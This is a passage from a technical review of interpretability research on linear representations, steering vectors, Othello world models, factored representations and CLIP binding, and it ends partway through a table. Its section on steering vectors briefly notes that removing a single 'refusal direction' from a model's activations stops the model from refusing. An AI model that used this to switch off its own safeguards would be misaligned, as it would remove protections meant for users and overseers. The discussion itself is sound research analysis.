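*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified language. In this model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and the preceding text determines some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male. A network learns a vector for each text and each word and predicts the next word with the formula above.

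Their first argument concerns texts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds that the next word is female rather than male are the same after every such text, whatever the word's other attributes. Then the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" must have the same inner product with each of these text vectors as the difference between "woman" and "man". The two differences are therefore identical, except for any component orthogonal to every text vector in the group. But Jiang and colleagues regard equal odds in every context as a stringent condition, and the odds of a female word do differ between nurses and monarchs.

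The second argument needs no such condition and concerns texts that make gender clear. The model should make "king" far less likely than "queen" after a text about a woman, and the reverse after a text about a man. The difference between the two word vectors therefore has to act as a classifier that separates female texts from male ones, and so does the difference between "actress" and "actor". Pushing a probability towards zero requires ever larger inner products between text and word vectors, and gradient descent then turns the classifier towards the direction with the widest margin between the two groups of texts. That direction depends only on the texts, which are the same for every word pair, so the pairs' differences become parallel. The proof covers one part of the training problem, with a simplified loss and fixed text vectors. A companion theorem allows the text vectors to be trained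 too, under a condition on their initial values.

This explanation also predicts when an attribute's direction should vary with context. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with three attributes on texts that always determined the first two. The shift for the second attribute then pointed in different directions depending on whether the first was present. Adding texts that determined other combinations of attributes removed this dependence. Whether a direction is context-independent can therefore depend on which attributes the training data leave undetermined, even when the architecture and attributes are the same.

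In simulations with the full range of texts and three to seven attributes, shifts for the same attribute had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means perfectly parallel). In LLaMA-2, the average shift between passages in two languages aligned better with the word-level shift for those languages than with word-level shifts for unrelated attributes, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

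### The last layer, and right angles by chance

Lee and colleagues correctly object that the theorems cover only the last layer. The theorems start from the formula for next-word probabilities, which holds only for the vector that the model multiplies directly by its word vectors. A vector from a middle layer first passes through many more nonlinear operations, and the theorems don't limit what those do to an edit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address intermediate layers. One part of the argument still applies at every layer. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations raises the reading of a probe with weights $v$ by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. But this is true of any vector $v$, and it doesn't establish how the edit affects what the model then does.

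The method also limits which attributes one can study. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that truthfulness has no word pairs like "king" and "queen", and that a single pair can differ in several attributes at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to attributes without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, though still only at the last layer.

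A more damaging criticism is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of the small Gemma model in the 2025 paper. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) argued in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* that the causal inner product strengthens this effect, because multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the word vectors as evenly as possible in all directions. They reran the later paper's code on categories of random, unrelated objects and found the same right angles, as they did with word vectors that had never been trained. Words for joy were also at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

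So right angles between separable attributes are poor evidence that a model has learned to represent those attributes separately. The exceptions in the 27-attribute experiment, where verb attributes overlapped with each other and so did language pairs, are hard to interpret because many of these attributes share words. The shifts from "follow" to "follows" and from "follow" to "following" both subtract the vector for "follow", so they would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the three word vectors were random and equally long.

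The criticism does not affect the finding that shifts for the *same* attribute align, because random shifts would not. It does change how to interpret the edits. An edit that turned "king" into "queen" is evidence of a direction for gender. The same edit left capitalization nearly unchanged, which is useful to know, but most vectors in a space this large would have done so too.

### Facts about countries and companies

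Most attributes of an entity have many possible values. Every country has its own capital, so there is no single shift for "capital" in the way that there is one for "female". What could be the same for all countries is a rule. If $s$ is the activation vector for a country at a middle layer and $o$ is the vector from which the model produces its answer, the rule might be

$$o\approx W_R\,s+b_R$$

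with one matrix $W_R$ and one offset $b_R$ for the relation $R$. The word-analogy method is the special case in which $W_R$ leaves every vector unchanged and only $b_R$ does any work.

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, estimated such rules and measured how often they gave the model's own answer, which they called faithfulness. The rules predicted the model's answers well on most relations, but not on the relation between a company and its chief executive. The model GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet none of the linear methods exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. GPT-J has evidently stored these names, but no common linear rule extracts them from the vector for the company.

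Training data may account for the difference. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found that a linear rule tends to exist when a relation's subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, and tends to be missing when they seldom do. Nobody has established whether this frequency causes the linear rule or only correlates with it.

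Frequency also suggests a less interesting explanation of the successes. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) tested whether one can predict which relations will be linear without using the relation. The test gave the model the subject in a neutral prompt, applied a single linear readout at a fixed layer, and checked how highly the readout ranked the model's eventual answer. It ranked the answer highly for exactly the relations that have faithful linear rules. The paper favours salience as the explanation, meaning how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer. On this account, the model already strongly associates "France" with "Paris" before it is asked about capitals, and the rule for capitals only needs to amplify that association. The rule would then be real, but it would be little evidence about whether the model has a reusable representation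 of "capital of".

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as the share of subjects for which the rule's top token is correct. If most subjects have the same answer, a rule that always gives that answer will score well. Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026) warn of this inflation in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They also compared faithfulness with a separate measure of how well a linear rule fits the activation vectors. Across relations, the two measures correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 in four models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), so repeated default answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, both measures concern whether a rule exists, not whether the model uses it.

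### Editing one attribute of a city

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires editing it. A model that can name the country Paris is in can also name its continent and language, and all this information passes through the vector at the word "Paris". If country has its own representation, it should be possible to replace it without changing the other attributes.

Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for the part of the vector to replace. It takes a base vector $h_b$, say for Paris, and a source vector $h_s$, say for Tokyo, and computes

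$$h_{\text{new}}=R^\top\big[(I-\Pi)\,R\,h_b+\Pi\,R\,h_s\big]$$

The matrix $R$ rotates both vectors into new coordinates. $\Pi$ selects a few coordinates to copy from Tokyo's vector, and $I-\Pi$ keeps the others from Paris's. The transpose $R^\top$ rotates the result back. The researcher chooses the number of copied coordinates in advance, and training finds a rotation for which the edited model gives the desired answers.

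The rotation matters because an attribute may not correspond to a single entry of the vector. Suppose Paris is (3, 1) and Tokyo is (7, 1), where the sum of the two entries encodes the country and the first minus the second encodes the continent. Copying the first entry from Tokyo to Paris gives (7, 1), which is Tokyo's vector, and copying the second changes nothing. Copying the sum and keeping the difference gives (5, 3), which encodes Tokyo's country and Paris's continent.

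Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called RAVEL to compare methods on this task, using cities, people and several other kinds of entity. The cause score is the proportion of edits after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute, such as Japan for the country of Paris. The isolate score is the proportion of questions about other attributes that the model still answers as it did before the edit, such as Europe for the continent of Paris. The benchmark averages the two because a high score on either one alone is easy to get. Replacing the entire vector would ideally score 100% on cause and 0% on isolate, and doing nothing would score the reverse, so both average 50%. The tests hold out some entities or some prompts from training, so success is evidence of reuse.

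Huang and colleagues compared principal components, SAE features, linear probes, selections of individual neurons and distributed alignment search. On Llama-2-7B, a multi-task version of distributed alignment search, which trains its rotation to change the target attribute while preserving the others, gave the best results. The comparison is somewhat uneven because distributed alignment search learns from the behaviour that the benchmark scores, whereas principal components and SAEs learn without labels. Its success is good evidence that a suitable set of directions exists but weaker evidence about how the unedited model works, and researchers dispute whether a subspace found this way is always one that the model normally uses.

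A low isolate score is also ambiguous. Country and continent are not causally separable in the sense of Park, Choe and Veitch, because no real city is in both Japan and Europe. A model might represent the country in a single direction and compute the continent from it at a later layer. Changing the country would then also change the continent, so the edit would fail the test even though the country representation was reusable.

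### Steering vectors from one input to the next

Steering vectors for behaviour raise the same question more broadly, because the attribute is a tendency, such as refusing or flattering, and the context can be any prompt. A common method, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For each question, it subtracts the second answer's activation vector from the first's. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

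Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly. According to Braun's summary of their results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a vector often works on average, but on some inputs it has no effect or pushes the model the wrong way, and some behaviours do not respond to steering at all. Vectors also transfer poorly to prompts unlike those used to create them, and a vector's effect can even reverse within one conversation.

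Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found two properties of Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations that predicted these failures. The first, directional agreement, is the cosine similarity between the activation differences for individual questions and their average. The second is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the line that joins their means. Behaviours with higher agreement and better separation were easier to steer reliably.

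The cube-and-ball example shows why both separation and cosine similarity are worth measuring. Red and blue separate perfectly along the average colour shift, but the cosine similarity between each object's own colour shift and that average is only 0.71. A steering vector for red would therefore look excellent if one measured only separation. For shape, the corresponding cosine similarity is 1.

When there are few examples, a small positive cosine similarity between each shift and the average shift may not show agreement, because the average includes the shift being compared. If $n$ shifts of equal length are all at right angles to each other, each still has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt n$ with their average, which is 0.2 for 25 shifts. Park, Choe and Veitch removed this effect for word pairs by leaving each example out of the average it was compared with.

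Braun concludes that steering fails when the model's representation of the behaviour is not close to a single direction. The predictors are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the possibility that the questions mix several behaviours under one name, each well represented by its own direction. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to split the questions into groups and check whether agreement is high within each.

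Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions yet worked about equally well, which makes it hard to identify any one of them with the behaviour. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others, so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the particular vector.

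The criterion for success also depends on the operation. Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse by adding a vector to its activations, and stopped it from refusing by removing the component along the same direction. They reported a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues point out that the two edits use different properties of the vector. Its length matters when it is added, but removing the component uses only the line along which the vector lies, so doubling or reversing the vector would make no difference. The first edit shows that a shift of a certain size is enough to produce refusal, and the second shows that refusal on the tested prompts depends on something along that line. Showing that refusal is context-independent would require both results on many kinds of prompts, with the same vector and the same strength.

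## Small networks trained on data whose true attributes are known

When a steering vector for refusal fails on some prompts, it is hard to say why, because nobody has a correct list of the attributes that a language model distinguishes. Refusal may not be one of them. Some researchers therefore train small networks on data from a game or a program, where they know which attributes produced the data. Others compare two networks that compute the same function.

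### Whose disc is on the square

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs turns them over to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from random games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model learned to predict legal next moves, although the training data didn't include the rules or the board.

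Linear probes read the ownership of discs from such a network far better than their colour. Li and colleagues had probed only for colour. Probes with an extra non-linear layer could read it, so they concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for ownership, labelling the current player's discs "mine" and the opponent's "yours".

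| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear colour probes' 75% accuracy includes empty squares, which make up about 46% of the board when averaged over a sixty-move game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%, so the linear probes probably detected little more than whether a square was occupied.

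A small calculation shows why. Let $m$ be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. The colour of a disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m\,t$$

Suppose the activation vector contains $m v$ for some fixed direction $v$. Replacing a white disc with a black one then adds $2v$ on Black's turns and subtracts $2v$ on White's. The average shift is zero, as in the earlier example of an entry that encodes colour one way in cubes and the reverse in balls. A colour probe trained only on Black's turns would misclassify every disc on White's. Training on both doesn't help, because colour is the product of $m$ and $t$, which no weighted sum of the two can equal. A probe with an extra layer can compute it.

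So the same activation vectors encode a disc's ownership independently of context, but not its colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which obtained nearly identical accuracies, gives a plausible reason: whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. The network can use the same computation on every turn if it encodes ownership, but would need separate computations for Black and White if it encoded colour.

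Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this representation. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer to change one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Since the legal moves depend on many squares, an edit that seriously disturbed the representation of the rest of the board would have produced more errors.

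The result holds across games and turns, but not across squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues also use separate directions for each square. The network may therefore represent "mine" in a corner and "mine" in the centre in unrelated ways. Its representation of the board also doesn't explain all of its predictions. From about the thirtieth move, the network often reached the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine the board with some shortcut.

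We can likewise ask of any later claim that an attribute depends on context whether the dependence would disappear if the same inputs were described differently. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. This network represents squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly.

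A researcher who may choose any label can make almost anything look context-independent. In the reversed cube-and-ball example, the attribute "blue cube or red ball" has a single direction, but finding it would not count as a discovery. The attribute "mine" is more credible because it comes from the rules of the game, its definition is the same for every square, and edits along its directions change the predictions correctly. Relabelling also doesn't always produce a single direction. In the original cube-and-ball table, the colour shifts for the two objects are at right angles, and they remain so if we swap the colour names for one object.

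### Five hidden processes in one sequence

The rules of Othello suggest which attributes a network might represent, but not how many dimensions those attributes should occupy. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) designed data for which they could calculate both.

Five random processes run side by side, each with a hidden state that changes over time. At every step, three of them each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) receives only these tokens and learns to predict the next one, and nothing in the data indicates that a token stands for five symbols.

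To predict well, the network has to estimate the hidden state of each process from the tokens so far. For a process with three possible states, the estimate consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to specify it. The other two processes don't have a finite set of states, but their estimates also vary in two dimensions.

The network could store these estimates in two ways, which are easiest to see with two processes that have two states each. Let $p$ be the probability that the first process is in its first state, and $q$ the same for the second. A *joint* encoding stores the probability of every combination:

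$$\big(pq,\;\; p(1-q),\;\; (1-p)q,\;\; (1-p)(1-q)\big)$$

A *factored* encoding stores only $(p, q)$. The joint encoding is the tensor product of $(p, 1-p)$ and $(q, 1-q)$. Smolensky used tensor products to bind fillers to roles.

When $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the factored encoding shifts by (1, 0) whatever $q$ is. The joint encoding shifts by (1, 0, −1, 0) if $q=1$ and by (0, 1, 0, −1) if $q=0$, and these two shifts are at right angles. Only the factored encoding therefore represents the first process independently of context, although both encodings contain the same information as long as the processes are independent. Recovering $p$ with a linear probe doesn't distinguish the two encodings, because $p$ is also the sum of the first two entries of the joint vector.

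Shai and colleagues found that linear regression recovered the estimates for all five processes, but they noted that this alone doesn't show that the network stores them separately. The number of dimensions is more informative. For five processes, the joint encoding needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. Because some dimensions vary more than others, the first 135 principal components would hold 95% of the variation in the joint encoding, compared with 10 in the factored one. The number of components needed to reach 95% in the network was about 100 before training and settled at 11.

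They then looked for the subspace of activations that encodes each process. They held the symbols of four processes fixed, varied those of the fifth, and subtracted the average activation vector for each fixed setting. They pooled the results over many settings and used the principal components to define the fifth process's subspace. This tests reuse directly, because a joint encoding would make the activations shift in different directions under different settings, spreading the pooled vectors over many dimensions. Three of the processes needed about two dimensions each, as predicted, and the other two needed about four.

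Those figures add up to 14, whereas the vectors for all five processes together occupied 12 dimensions. Shai and colleagues took this as evidence that the subspaces are nearly at right angles, but dimensions add up whenever subspaces share no direction. Two lines that meet at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. Their second measure does test the angles:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos^2\theta_i$$

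Here $d$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between matching directions in the two subspaces. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one lies inside the other. Training reduced the overlap markedly for all ten pairs of processes, though only for the first two principal components of each. The objection that random directions are nearly at right angles anyway is weaker here than it was against the causal inner product, because the untrained network had just as many dimensions and its subspaces overlapped substantially.

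Lack of space does not explain the result either. The main network's activation vectors had length 120, too short for the full joint encoding, but networks with vectors of length 480 showed the same result. The separation was already present in the vectors that represent the input tokens. These occupied about 12 dimensions, the number that five separate symbols require (two for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice). The network had learned from the statistics alone to represent its 432 tokens as combinations of five symbols.

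### When the processes are not independent

The factored encoding can remain accurate even when the processes influence one another. Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, so that the symbol from one process changed the rules governing the next. The network can infer each symbol, and therefore which rules apply, from the token, so it can still update each estimate separately. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

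Noise makes a factored encoding lose information. In another experiment, a random token replaced the true one with some probability between 0.1% and 50%, and the network couldn't see which tokens had been replaced. If one of the five symbols in a token looks improbable, the whole token is more likely to be a replacement, so the other four symbols deserve less weight too. The best estimates for the five processes are then correlated, and a factored encoding can't represent the correlation. In the two-process example, the joint vectors (½, 0, 0, ½) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) both have $p=q=½$, although the two processes always have matching states in the first and are independent in the second.

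At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 dimensions with noise of up to 5%, but with 10% or more, the number of dimensions later grew as the network reduced its remaining error. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored representations, even where these make predictions worse.

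The early collapse is a clear result, but a built-in preference is not the only possible explanation. The five separate estimates may account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction, in which case any network that learns gradually would learn them first and the correlations later. The preference is also weaker in older architectures. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, but one with 64 used about 16. Shai and colleagues did not test whether editing one subspace changes only the predictions for its process, so the experiments are evidence about how the representations form, not how the network uses them.

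### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that conventional training on a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, even in networks whose outputs are perfect. A representation is *fractured* if separate pieces of a network do the same job in different contexts, and *entangled* if things that should vary separately affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation.

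Each network in these experiments draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording one neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture of what that neuron does. A researcher can therefore inspect the network's behaviour on all of its inputs, which is impossible for a language model.

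The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation made by randomly changing the networks that generated the parents. Nobody set a target. Users often continued from pictures that others had published, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' images look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and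 the symmetry appears only at the output.

To see which features of each network's picture were easy to change, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture. One weight in the evolved skull network changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the pictures and broke their symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to be typical while showing both methods at their best, and released the complete set.

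A weight sweep changes the network's function for all inputs at once, whereas the steering in earlier sections changes the activations for one input. The two parts of the hypothesis still correspond to familiar questions, with pixel position as the context. If the network is fractured, the left and right sides of the skull do not share a feature, and if it is entangled, a change to the mouth also changes something else.

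However, the sweeps may favour the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures from randomly altered networks, so a network whose altered copies still produced good pictures had more descendants. Gradient descent evaluated only the picture from the current weights. The evolved network also uses few of the connections in its layered form, while gradient descent could use them all, so the two networks differ in sparsity as well as in the search method that produced them.

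Kumar and colleagues also tested other explanations for the disorder. The trained network might have orderly features that aren't aligned with single neurons, which is the problem of coordinates again, so they examined principal components and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the evolved network's skull changed coherently. The unusual mixture of activation functions in these networks didn't cause the disorder either, since networks that used only ReLU, a standard activation function, showed the same disorder.

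Evolving a network doesn't guarantee that its representation will be orderly. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), who ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human users. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but no single weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth.

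### From pictures to language models

The argument is weakest where it extends from a network that draws one skull to a language model, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy domain. Later work has not yet broadened the evidence much, since *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) again take their examples of unified networks from Picbreeder.

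For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour, which is weak evidence for or against fracture. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese every time. They call this clear evidence of separate mechanisms for addition, but a single mechanism could also fail if it received an inaccurate representation of the numbers of animals. GPT-4 made no such mistakes. They point out that this doesn't show that GPT-4 uses a single mechanism, because a fractured network can also give the right output everywhere, as the skull shows.

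The Othello network provides better evidence because researchers examined its internal computation. A 2024 analysis cited by Kumar and colleagues found that the network updates its representation of the board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The network can therefore represent a disc's owner along the same direction in every game, even though it computes the owner through a collection of special cases. Probing or editing a single layer will not reveal those special cases.

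### Training conditions that favour reuse

Shai and colleagues describe their results as a reason for "representational optimism", the view that Kumar and colleagues question. The two studies used very different training data, so they conflict less than this suggests. The five processes varied independently and appeared in many combinations, while the skull network was trained on only one skull. Nothing in its data showed that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same, so there was no reason to represent the mouth separately. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in their simplified language, where the direction for an attribute became constant only once the training texts left enough combinations of attributes open.

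The missing symmetry is harder to explain in this way, because the symmetry was visible in the single picture. The training objective does not favor sharing, since a network that computes the two sides separately has the same error as one that computes them once. But joint and factored encodings of independent processes also have equal error, and in that case the network learned the more economical factored encoding. Architecture may partly explain the difference. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions for Picbreeder-style pictures, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

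Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning. The ancestors of the evolved skull became symmetric between the 20th and 36th generation, long before they resembled a face, and every later change built on that symmetry. Gradient descent, in contrast, trained a network directly on the finished skull. But the transformers of Shai and colleagues reached a factored encoding early without any planned order of training, and some of them moved away from it later when representing correlations in the data improved their predictions. Learning simple structure first may therefore help, but it doesn't require a curriculum, and further training can undo the factored encoding.

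The two studies also test different kinds of reuse. Three of the five processes in the main experiment were identical copies. The network stored their estimates in separate subspaces, which makes it factored. A unified network in the sense of Kumar and colleagues would also use one mechanism to update all three estimates, but nobody checked whether this network does. It could be factored and still be fractured, with a separate mechanism for updating each estimate.

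Kumar and colleagues propose, as future work, training a single network on two, four, eight or more skulls. If the mouth and eyes varied independently across the skulls, the results of Shai and colleagues suggest that the network would learn separate features for the mouth and the eyes. Those results give no reason to expect that the left and right eye would share a feature.

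## Colour and shape in image and text embeddings

In a picture of a single skull, the eyes and mouth can only belong to that skull. When a picture contains several objects, a network has to represent which attributes are present and which of them belong to the same object. Researchers call the second task binding. It is a particular problem for embedding models, which turn a whole picture or caption into a single activation vector, the embedding, so that a program can compare inputs by the angle between their vectors.

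If an embedding is a plain sum of attribute vectors, a red cube beside a blue ball gets the same embedding as a blue cube beside a red ball, and no probe can distinguish them. An embedding that binds colours to shapes therefore cannot be a plain sum. The question is whether it can bind them and still reuse its attributes.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, define two abilities that a model needs. The model gives each scene a score for queries such as "red" or "red cube". Concept recognition means that every colour in the scene scores higher than every absent colour, and likewise for shapes. (A concept here is one value of an attribute.) Object recognition is the same condition for whole objects:

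$$\min_{o\in O(s)}\text{score}(s,o)\;>\;\max_{o'\notin O(s)}\text{score}(s,o')$$

where $O(s)$ is the set of objects in scene $s$. A model binds if it meets both conditions. The plain sum can meet the first but not the second, since it gives "red cube" the same score in both pictures and only one of them contains a red cube.

### CLIP and the swapped caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on pairs of images and captions pushes each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that CLIP often treats images and captions as unordered bags of concepts. In the usual test, CLIP has to choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped.

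Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the test on synthetic scenes with two objects, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, which contains rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, which contains photorealistic scenes with coloured animals.

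They then tested each encoder separately. They trained a separate linear probe to read the colour of each kind of object, such as one for cubes and another for spheres. On new scenes the probes were right 95 to 99% of the time for images and 99 to 100% for text. The paper compares the CLEVR figures with 12%, the accuracy of a random guess among eight colours. They are also far above a fairer baseline of about 50%, the accuracy of a probe that could detect which two colours were present but had to guess which object had which.

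In a further check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to identify which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes for the colour of a given object reached 66% accuracy on the image embeddings and 85% on the text embeddings. A true bag of concepts would have given about 50%, so the text encoder evidently retained much of the information about which colour belonged to which object without being trained to.

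A second experiment avoids the two-colour guess. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere, which added no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, whereas matching the pictures to captions was no better than chance.

So both encoders represent which colour goes with which object, but comparing their outputs does not use this. The probes' weights show why. For the same object and colour, the weights for images and for text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore multiplied the text embeddings by a matrix $A$, leaving CLIP itself unchanged, and scored each pair by

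$$\langle f_{\text{image}},\; A\,f_{\text{text}}\rangle$$

They trained $A$ to prefer correct captions over swapped ones. Accuracy on the two-caption test rose to 95% on CLEVR and 94% on PUG:SPARE, and the cosine similarity of the probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. On a benchmark of attributes in real photographs, the gain was smaller, from 63% to 69%.

This shows that the binding was present in both encoders, but not that both use the same rule to combine colour and shape. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, while CLEVR has only 24 kinds of object (eight colours and three shapes), so the matrix could match each object's text vector to its image vector one by one. Testing for a shared rule requires objects absent from training, which this experiment did not include.

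### Scenes as sums of objects

To examine how the embeddings hold this information, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then tried to rebuild each two-object scene by adding two object vectors. For comparison, they used one vector for each colour and each shape, which is the bag of concepts. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between scenes that the sum explains, once using the same vector for an object wherever it appears and once using a separate vector for each position.

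| CLIP embeddings | Parts added | $R^2$, any position | $R^2$, by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Objects | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Text | Concepts | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Images (PUG:SPARE) | Objects | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Images (PUG:SPARE) | Concepts | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The embedding of a scene is therefore close to a sum of vectors for its objects. An untrained text encoder scored only 0.47 and 0.69 on the same test. The sum also approximates the embeddings of CLEVR scenes with three objects, though less well ($R^2$ of 0.72). In a set of 625 generated pictures of patterned mugs, chairs and other objects, the reconstructed embedding was nearest to the correct scene 54% of the time, against 0.16% by chance.

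A sum of objects can represent binding even though a sum of concepts can't. Each object vector has a part for its colour, a part for its shape and an interaction:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+i_{\text{red cube}}$$

If we subtract the scene "blue cube, red ball" from "red cube, blue ball", the colours and shapes cancel, and what remains is

$$i_{\text{red cube}}+i_{\text{blue ball}}-i_{\text{blue cube}}-i_{\text{red ball}}$$

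The interactions contain all the information about binding. In the cube-and-ball example, the four vectors give (4, 2) and (2, 4) for the two scenes, which differ only because colour shifts the cube and the ball differently. A high $R^2$ for concepts is therefore no evidence about binding. The concept vectors explain 83% of the variation in text embeddings but do not distinguish the swapped captions.

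To test whether the object vectors can be reused, Uselis and colleagues edited scenes by subtracting one object and adding another:

$$\tilde z=f(s)-u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{green cube}}$$

On CLEVR, when the two objects in the original scene differed in both colour and shape, the result with the averaged vectors was always closest to a scene with the intended objects. With object vectors from pictures of single objects, the success rate was 97%. When the two objects shared a colour or a shape, the rate fell to 38% with the averaged vectors and 8% with the single-object ones. In text, it fell from 99% to 73%.

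Uselis and colleagues suggest that objects with a common attribute overlap in the embedding. An encoder might represent red about as strongly for two red objects as for one. In a scene with a red cube and a red ball, editing the embedding to turn the cube green would then also remove the ball's red. Their finding that weaker edits often worked better when objects shared an attribute fits this explanation. Whether or not this is the reason, an object's vector can be reused only if the neighbouring object is different enough.

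### Subtracting the concepts

To separate colours and shapes from the objects that have them, Uselis and colleagues next subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene's embedding and trained new linear probes on the remainder.

| What they subtracted | Text: concepts | Text: objects | Images: concepts | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
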